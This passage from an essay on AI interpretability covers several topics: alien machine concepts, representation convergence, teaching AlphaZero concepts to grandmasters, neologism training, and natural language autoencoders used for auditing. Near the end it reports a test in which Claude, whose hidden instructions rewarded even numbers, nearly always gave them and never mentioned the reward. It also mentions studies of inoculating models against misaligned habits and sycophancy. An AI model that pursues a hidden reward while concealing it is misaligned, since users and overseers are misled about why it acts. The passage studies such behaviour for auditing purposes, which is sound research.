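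Both teams complain that labelled features covered too little and helped too seldom, though neither says its old labels were meaningless. The change affects which concepts researchers are likely to find. A pair of prompts about evaluation awareness can yield a direction only for something researchers already had in mind, just as *Network Dissection* could find only the concepts on its list. Tools that produce English text can combine words in new ways, but the words are still human ones. The DeepMind team still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but a person or a language model must then name those things. If a direction tracks something that English has no word for, the labeller will probably pick the nearest word or mark the direction as uninterpretable.

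## Concepts that models may have and people lack

A direction that a labeller marks as uninterpretable might track a concept that people could never come to grasp.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the worry with two sets. *C*ₘ contains the concepts a machine understands, and *C*ₕ contains the concepts people understand. The difference between them,

*C*ₘ ∖ *C*ₕ

contains every concept that the machine has and people lack. A concept in this difference is alien if it matters to the model's computation and nobody could ever translate it into human terms.

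People may lack some concepts only because they have no word for them. For example, a model might have a direction that is active on the last thing people say before they change the subject. English has no noun for such remarks, but most speakers could pick them out once someone described them. Other concepts take effort to learn. A newcomer to quantum mechanics needs a few months of lectures and problems to understand what spin is. An alien concept is one that people could not learn from any explanation, however patiently they studied.

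A concept is not alien if someone can learn it from a model. It is hard to show that a concept is alien, because even if everyone has failed to learn it so far, a better explanation might still succeed.

Whether models have concepts that people lack also depends on what counts as grasping a concept. For Strevens, it means being able to recognise instances, with instruments if necessary. A computer that calculates a direction's strength is such an instrument, so anyone with one can recognise instances of any direction. By that standard, no concept in a network is alien to people. The question is more interesting if grasping a concept requires recognising new instances without running the network.

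### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that humans can understand everything (in the strong form) or most things (in the weak form) important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. They leave the class for others to define, and say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. But they argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form, since researchers can hardly explain a model if most of its concepts are beyond human understanding.

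An explanation can count as understandable even if people need a long time, notes, diagrams or other aids to follow it. But it has to be short compared with the network. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of inputs, so a full list of the weights doesn't qualify.

The principle requires only that people could learn the concepts networks have that people don't yet have, so unfamiliar concepts in today's networks are not evidence against it.

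Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can understand any other mind of the same class. But the comparison gives the principle little support, because the woman who had all of a network's weights could simulate the network perfectly without understanding it.

### Patterns that look like noise

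The best-known evidence for concepts that people lack comes from image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had known for years that a change too faint for people to notice could make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered every picture in a training set in this way until an existing network put it in a randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary pictures with random labels.

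They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. On a standard set with ten classes, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could only have learned to recognize cats from the faint patterns, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in 2020 that these patterns might be real properties of cats that human vision misses, or artefacts of how networks process pictures, as lens flare is an artefact of cameras. Artefacts can still be useful to someone who has a theory of how they arise. Astronomers, for example, use a shift in the colour of a star's light to calculate how fast the star is moving.

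On either reading, the experiment shows that people cannot *see* the patterns. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they have a concept of it. To show that the patterns are alien, one would have to show that no description, statistical or otherwise, would help people understand them.

### The lion and the top quark

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) makes a bolder case, based on networks that learn from simulated data to identify top quarks (unstable particles) by what they decay into. These networks do significantly better than methods based on physicists' own knowledge. Researchers can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this extra performance is the key to the network's power and will grow. He suspects that machines may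 use concepts more powerful than symmetry that people will never understand, and he sees no more reason to expect an explanation than to expect a cat to learn calculus.

The extra performance shows that the physicists' list of quantities is incomplete, but not what is missing. It could be many small corrections, each easy to state, or one unfamiliar concept that a student could learn. The Othello network seemed to represent the board in a complicated code until someone thought to describe the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

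Schwartz also quotes Wittgenstein: "If a lion could talk, we would not understand him." In the *Investigations*, this comes shortly after a remark about a traveller in a country with strange traditions, who may know the language and still be unable to make sense of the people. He doesn't understand them because he has not lived as they do, and staying longer could change that. So the lion remark is a better argument for the importance of a shared way of life than for the existence of concepts beyond the human intellect. It also fits language models badly, because most of what they have learned to talk about is human life.

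### Many mechanisms for one sum

Beckmann and Queloz call language models "strange minds" for a different reason. Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. Claude 3.5 instead runs several mechanisms side by side. One puts the sum at about 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

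Models can recall facts in the same way. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, including football. Another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

People look for a few general principles because they cannot keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind at once. A network has no such limit, so Beckmann and Queloz argue that simplicity may not be necessary for every kind of understanding.

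Beckmann and Queloz can describe each of these mechanisms in a sentence, so none of them is alien. The difficulty is how many there are. If a complete explanation of one answer needed 100,000 such sentences, a person could understand each sentence and still not understand the answer. Even if every concept in the network had an English name, that would count against explanatory optimism, which requires a short explanation.

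### Davidson and the nine-year-olds

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a wholly alien system of concepts makes no sense. He held that two creatures have different conceptual schemes only if neither can translate the other's language, and he asked what would make an untranslatable system a conceptual scheme at all.

One answer is that the creatures' language organises the world. Organising the world means sorting the things in it, as organising a wardrobe means sorting the shirts and shoes. We can begin to translate the language if it sorts things that we can also pick out. Otherwise, we have no reason to say that it sorts anything.

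Another answer is that the scheme fits the evidence. Davidson thought that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He followed the logician Alfred Tarski in holding that we understand truth in another language through translation. To say what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, an English speaker has to say that snow is white. Without translation, it is unclear what it would mean to call the creatures' sentences true.

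Davidson also discussed cases in which translation only partly fails. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, another kind of two-masted boat, he may have misjudged where the rear mast is, or he may use the word differently. An interpreter has to decide whether the friend has a different belief or a different concept, and Davidson thought no clear line separates the two. The researcher whose wolf direction responded to sledge dogs had to make the same choice about the model.

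Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk and reason, but they could never learn general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If no cleverer people existed, and a philosopher among them used Davidson's argument to conclude that they could conceive of everything there is, he would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason why we could not be in the same position.

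A follower of Davidson can rightly say that the nine-year-olds share most of their concepts with us, so their scheme is not *wholly* untranslatable. But few people worry that a language model is wholly untranslatable. The worry is that a model writes fluent English while relying on a few concepts that nobody can follow, which is what Nagel's example describes.

Davidson's interpreter can tell that a sound expresses a concept only by starting to interpret it. With a network, researchers can measure whether a direction carries information, and whether the network's predictions get worse without it, before anyone can say what the direction is about. No one has translated the faint patterns in pictures of cats, but there is good evidence that they help networks make predictions. Davidson could still deny that they are concepts.

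### Do capable models come to agree?

Models would be less likely to have concepts that people lack if the structure of the world led every capable system to represent it in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, including pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to arrive at simple solutions.

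To test this, they used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted the items that appeared on both lists:

score = number of shared neighbours ÷ *k*, averaged over all the pairs

With *k* = 10, two shared neighbours give a score of 0.2. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

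They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised network that learns which things occur together. Apart from a constant, the similarity it assigns to *a* and *b* is

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If snow and sledges occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities would be the same in pictures as in text, and the two networks would agree perfectly. Huh and colleagues accept that real data aren't like this. For example, it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

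*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus about what the representations converge to. Other recent tests have been less favourable to convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much similarity between networks arises by chance by shuffling captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. On some measures, larger networks still looked more alike, partly because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers and larger networks have more layers to compare. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Correcting for chance lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for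 shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree closely even about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so a picture's nearest neighbour might not be very similar to it. When they searched among 15 million pairs instead, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, an image model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with one about the same make of car. The score held steady only when they increased the number of neighbours as the collection grew.

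Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from a finer test. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA similarity still increased with language model size, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

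There is good evidence that models agree on coarse categories, but only weak evidence that they agree on finer ones. Convergence therefore gives limited support to explanatory optimism, because a model could sort things into animals, vehicles and buildings as we do and still use alien concepts for finer distinctions. The tests also mostly compare models with one another, and two models could share a concept that no human has. But disagreement between models isn't a sign of alien concepts either, since one model could group things by pose and another by make, and both are ordinary human ideas.

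One result in Huh and colleagues' paper compares models with people. Language models trained only on text represented the distances between colours much as people perceive them, and so did a method based on which colours occur together in pictures. Text was enough to recover much of how people see, at least for colour.

### Human text as a common source

Convergence may have a more ordinary cause than the structure of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a similarity of 0.864 versus 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and language statistics, not to a common model of reality.

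This counts against the Platonic hypothesis, but it may help interpretability, because the language that models share is human language. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learning to predict text will learn only the distinctions that help it predict. People wrote most of the text, and their concepts affected which words they chose, so training a model to predict those words strongly favors tracking the same concepts.

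Text also contains patterns that its writers never noticed. Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" far more often than James Madison did, and in the 1960s statisticians used such habits to work out which of them had written some disputed essays. A language model could pick up thousands of these patterns. But the difference in the use of "upon" was easy to explain once someone had found it, which suggests that people could understand many such unfamiliar concepts.

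The argument from human text doesn't apply to every network. Schwartz's networks learned from simulated particles, and the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The argument is also weaker for language models later trained by trial and error on tasks such as programming, because what helps them succeed need not be anything a human writer had in mind.

### Same neighbours, different rules

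Even perfect similarity would not show that two systems have the same concept. Suppose one machine in a sorting office represents parcels by weight and sends those over 5 kg to the left. Another represents them by volume and sends those over 10 litres to the left. On Monday, six parcels arrive.

| Parcel | Weight (kg) | Volume (litres) | Both machines send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | right |
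| B | 2 | 4 | right |
| C | 3 | 6 | right |
| D | 7 | 14 | left |
| E | 8 | 16 | left |
| F | 9 | 18 | left |

The machines agree about every parcel. Each parcel has the same two nearest neighbours in both machines, so the neighbour score is 1. The distances between parcels differ only by a factor of two, which CKA ignores, so its score is also perfect.

On Tuesday a pillow arrives that weighs 1 kg and takes up 17 litres. The first machine puts it closest to A and B and sends it right, while the second puts it closest to E and F and sends it left. One machine had been sorting by "heavy" and the other by "bulky", but Monday's parcels could not have shown this difference.

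A wider range of parcels solves this problem, but not every problem of this kind. Renaming the tokens turned the modular addition network into a multiplier, but comparing its activations before and after would have shown no difference.

Landau and Keren (2026) make the same point about the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Similar arrangements can show that two systems organise information in similar ways, but not why a state has one content rather than another. Landau and Keren suggest asking what a state does for the system and which later parts use it. For the sorting machines, that means finding out whether the number that controls the gate comes from a scale or a camera.

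### Which concepts would need a shared practice

Concepts that people merely lack a word for give the practice requirement little support. Once a researcher has described the direction that represents remarks made before a change of subject, her colleagues can look for examples, argue about borderline cases and agree on a name. If Premise 3 is true, this practice among researchers provides the standard that the premise requires, and the network only has to supply activations.

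Requiring shared practices makes no practical difference for alien concepts. Defenders and critics of the requirement will agree that nobody can understand these concepts, the defenders because people could not share a practice of using them, and the critics because nobody could grasp an explanation of them.

The two sides do disagree about whether there is anything to understand. On a teleological theory, an alien state could be about something, and could be wrong about it, even if no person ever found out what it was. A defender of Premise 3 can't say this unless models have a practice of their own, because she thinks concepts have standards only within a practice. Her premise implies that a network outside every practice has no concepts at all, which puts her closer to Davidson than to Schwartz. She therefore can't use alien concepts as a reason to accept the practice requirement.

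The requirement is most plausible for concepts that people could learn with effort. Teachers can correct a student of quantum mechanics, but no human expert can correct someone learning a concept that only a network has. She could check her guesses against the direction in the network's activations that represents the concept. But if the concept is defined as whatever activates that direction, the network can never be wrong, and she is learning to predict a machine. In chess, she can also check whether moves that rely on the concept win or lose. Experiments can test whether examples and a check of this kind are enough, or whether she also needs some exchange with the model.

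## Teaching and naming machine concepts

According to premise 4, researchers and models share no practice that covers the model's internal states. In a shared practice, both sides would apply concepts to new cases, point out each other's mistakes and change how they use the concepts in response. Attempts to exchange concepts with models have mostly been one-sided, like learning the names of birds from a field guide. The reader can use the names on new birds and look up her own mistakes, but she can't correct the book.

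### Chess puzzles for world champions

The most ambitious attempt to teach people a network's concepts used the chess program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

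AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

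*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of a worse one. The method favours directions with few non-zero entries. For a plan whose point is to avoid something, the inequality is the other way round. So a concept here is whatever the good plan has consistently more of, or less of, than the bad ones, and nobody has to say in advance what that is.

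The researchers searched two layers in which positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent dimensions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 versus 6,544 in the other). They found many candidate concepts, most of them useless or familiar.

To find out which concepts could be taught, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a given concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

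To check for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer reconstruction, which eliminated another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. But people may already have a concept that is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. A player may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too hard to carry out.

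In one of the resulting puzzles, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would keep attacking the enemy king. The withdrawal is slow, but it is the only way to keep the advantage.

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Which puzzles came first was random.

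| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. If the teaching had made no difference and each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would have been eight or more rises about 5% of the time.

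The study also had no control group of grandmasters who tried the second set of puzzles without any teaching, or after studying AlphaZero's games at random. The researchers made the second comparison only with their artificial students. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that players at this level look for such moves anyway.

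### Concepts or a useful habit

The grandmasters can't have succeeded by remembering moves, because the later puzzles were new. According to the preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. So they probably learned something that applies to new positions, though not necessarily AlphaZero's concepts.

Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what AlphaZero's plans in two puzzles for the same concept have in common. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero sends the bishop to the same square by a detour, which tempts Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defences. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn next to its own king. But the grandmaster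 who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles after the teaching, compared with none of the four before it.

A better test of grasp, in Strevens's sense, would mix the concept's puzzles with similar-looking positions in which the ordinary move is best. A player who had grasped the concept would tell the two kinds of position apart, while one who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get the ordinary positions wrong. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned several concepts or just this useful habit.

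Correction in this study went only from AlphaZero to the players, since a puzzle's right answer was the move AlphaZero had chosen. In the preprint, one grandmaster objected that one of AlphaZero's moves was wrong in practice. The complaint is reasonable, since people play against opponents who get tired and run short of time, but it had no effect on AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how the program replies. That would help them find out why a plan fails, but they still couldn't correct the program.

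If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they did so without a practice in which each side corrects the other. That would count against the strictest version of the practice requirement, at least in a game where winning and losing provide an independent standard.

### The case for new words

The grandmasters didn't need names for the concepts they were learning, but they would need names to discuss them, just as players now use the words "fork" and "pin."

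Existing chess vocabulary may not describe the later steps of a network's computation well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network of grandmaster strength in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But the Othello network's representation of the board also looked strange until researchers found better categories.

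Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability is a communication problem, and that solving it requires neologisms, new words that convey human concepts to machines or machine concepts to people. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even when the same word seems to fit both.

They also think that words encourage a useful level of abstraction. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Similarly, a complete account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, and a record of its inputs and outputs is too coarse.

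Their other reason for using new names is to counter confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks, and familiar words make it easy to think they have. Hewitt and colleagues would rename the "sentiment neuron" to remind people that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

A new name removes a misleading suggestion. But if researchers use it only to record when the neuron is active, it has no standard of correct use, just as the diarist's "S" has none.

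Hewitt and colleagues answer several opposing views. One is that larger models will come to share our concepts without any special effort. They reply that models that surpass people are likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours, and that people still can't explain why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes alters the answer completely. Another view is that a full map of a network's features and circuits would be enough. They doubt that such a map is practical for large models, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without thereby understanding it. A third view is that we need an exact mechanistic account with no abstraction. They reply that nobody would analyse a network atom by atom, so researchers have to choose a level of detail anyway.

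The most serious objection is that we already have all the words we need, because a long description can replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, allowing that a description may be possible for any concept, but they say it would often be cumbersome. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to come up with "houseboat". This is a good reason to invent words, but it means that understanding a model without them would be inconvenient, whereas the paper's title suggests it would be impossible.

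### Fitting one word to a frozen model

A language model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a neologism, or new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one row to this table and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They write prompts that contain the word and pair each with a chosen response that fits the intended meaning and a rejected response that does not. Training then adjusts the numbers in the new row until the word makes the chosen responses more likely. If a user never types the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

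Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), who tried the method on another model in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For each example, it is

−log σ(β(*c* − *r*)) − log σ(β*c*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *c* is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of the chosen response's probability, *r* is the same for the rejected response, and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. The second prevents training from widening the gap just by making both responses less likely. With β = 0.2, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, the total starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.18 if *c* reaches 10 and *r* reaches −5.

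Hewitt and colleagues first tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. They replaced the word "ensure" with a neologism in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length requirements when the prompt used "ensure", but often did when the prompt used the neologism.

They trained another word to make responses more varied, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

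Both of these words convey a human concept to a model. To get a concept from a model instead, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own responses to each question, and trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The word was supposed to capture what Gemma rates as good. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused, responding that it could not provide unsafe recipes. This is consistent with its scores, which were often lowest for refusals. However, the researchers could have learned that from the scores themselves, without a new word. The word's effect was also modest, with average scores of 3.8 for "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

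### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by asking a small version of Gemma to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts and asked Gemma twelve questions about each, such as what kind of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini, turned the replies into a single instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction to check whether it had the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They also tested single words that Gemma had listed as synonyms.

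The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
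| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that Gemma had never seen any of the words described. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes these results as evidence that language models can work with new concepts, even ones with no direct counterpart in common English. But these seven concepts don't support the claim about concepts with no direct counterpart, because the researchers created the training examples with plain English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible."

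The oddest result came from asking Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Its reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for "a record answer" left the length almost unchanged, so not every noun has this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

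Other synonyms may be remnants of how training began. For four of the concepts, the new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word that meant frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which have nothing to do with saying "like" and barely affected how often Gemma said it. Plug-in evaluation correctly rejected them.

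Passing the evaluation doesn't show that a description is accurate, though. The training examples for wrong answers were factually incorrect or otherwise flawed. The description was an instruction to give truncated answers, misspellings or random strings of characters, and it scored 127%. The evaluation measured only how wrong the answers were, so both falsehoods and gibberish counted. Similarly, the label "lying" passed its first tests even though the direction it named responds to averted eyes.

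It is also unclear how much the descriptions reveal about what Gemma knows. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes based the description on Gemma's behaviour, such as its frequent use of "like" in replies. A human reader could have done the same.

Park and colleagues found that their new words had little advantage over ordinary English for the human concepts they tried. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction. For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When the two new words were used together, the figure for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%. When the researchers asked what the word for child-friendly answers meant, the model's replies sometimes included made-up words, such as "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts at the new word, because training had given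 the model almost no practice in producing it.

### Newer words and stubborn readings

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained a word that a model can produce as well as read. They wanted to stop models from picking up bad habits from their training data, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. If every bad example comes with the same label, a model learns to associate the habit with the label. A user can bring the habit back by typing an English label, so Africa and Holmes used a neologism and removed it before releasing the model. In one test, typing the English label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier method and 0.1% of the time after theirs. Their method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

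The researchers taught the word partly through questions. The model had to name the behaviour in a piece of text, say whether it was present, decide which of two texts contained more of it, or choose a change that would remove it. This is more like teaching a word to a person, who must recognise examples as well as follow requests. Wrong replies were corrected by changing only the numbers that represent the word, about 20 kilobytes in all. The researchers already knew what the word was supposed to mean, and people who use the released model can't use the word.

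Models don't always change their reading of a word when given better information. *KoAGE* (2026) tested how well language models understand new Korean words and asked them how speakers had formed each one. Models tended to keep their existing analysis of a familiar word even when the question included the correct definition. The paper also simulated the communities in which new words had emerged. GPT-3.5 Turbo never formed a new word under the full procedure, but commercial models from 2025 and 2026 did so 65–100% of the time. This suggests that models can settle on words among themselves, but not that people would understand a word that models had coined for a concept of their own.

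### Steering with a word and understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues trained one word that people could use without being able to recognise what it stands for. It is used to prompt Gemma for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Anyone can understand this definition and type the word, but a reader comparing two answers usually can't tell which is more probable under Gemini without running it.

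Hewitt and colleagues measured how their new words changed models' answers, using word counts or another model as the judge. They did not test whether people understood the words, though this would be easy to do. People could read some answers produced using a word, then sort new answers by whether they fit the word, or predict what would happen if someone asked for the opposite.

The models did fairly well at using the words in new ways. When they were trained on a single phrasing, requests that combined two new words achieved 52% of the intended effect, and training on more phrasings raised this to 76%. Strong models can also learn a word within a conversation. With ten examples in the prompt, one version of Gemini achieved 96% of the intended effect on average, while the small version of Gemma achieved 46%. A user who saw a mistake could add another example and try again, but the model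 would not retain the word after the conversation ended.

Researchers received much less correction from the models. They had thought that "lack" had little to do with brevity, and changed their minds after testing the word in an experiment. An experiment had also corrected researchers in the Othello work. Nothing in Gemma's output disputed what they had said. No one in these studies misused a machine's concept, was corrected by the machine, and then used the concept better.

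So these experiments don't refute Premise 4 if a shared practice requires correction in both directions. The new words also refer to a model's inputs and outputs rather than the computation between them. AlphaZero's puzzles did come from directions in its activations, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. People and a model could correct each other about its activations only if the model made claims about them that researchers could check.

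## Models that put their own activations into words

Researchers now train language models to describe activations in ordinary English. Unlike a neologism, a word such as "rabbit" already has standards of correct use. So a model that describes activations in English might seem to get a shared practice along with the language.

But an English word can carry information unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Two spies may agree that "the roses are late" means that a ship has sailed. Someone who overhears them would understand every word but learn nothing about the ship. Whether a model's descriptions follow the standards of English depends on what happens in training when it uses a word wrongly.

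### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. It consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in the place where it would normally receive the embedding of a word, and writes a short text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads *z* without access to *h* and returns an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training adjusts both models to make the average of

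|*h* − *ĥ*|²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from the difference between *ĥ* and *h*. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes texts that led to good estimates more likely. The model under study stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking a trained copy describes its activations.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose a model is about to write a rhyme about a rabbit, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8).

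| Text *z* | Estimate *ĥ* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A rhyme about a rabbit | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| A recipe for soup | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| A rhyme about a rabbit, copied from a Victorian book | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 |

There is no Victorian book, but the reconstructor returns the same estimate whether or not the verbalizer mentions one. Training discourages a false detail only if the detail makes the estimate worse, so it does not discourage this one.

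The objective does not require English either. In some early runs the text became garbled while the estimates improved. So the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on its answers. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this way of writing. The descriptions are in readable English because of Claude's examples and the penalty.

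The researchers score each pair by dividing its average error by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect pair scores 1, and a pair that always guesses the mean scores 0. The head start alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What auditors have learned from the descriptions

The best evidence that the descriptions capture something comes from editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of Claude's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then used the reconstructor to estimate an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference between the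 two estimates to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

In another test, a user asked for an odd number while Claude's instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the new word was not the one they wanted Claude to write.

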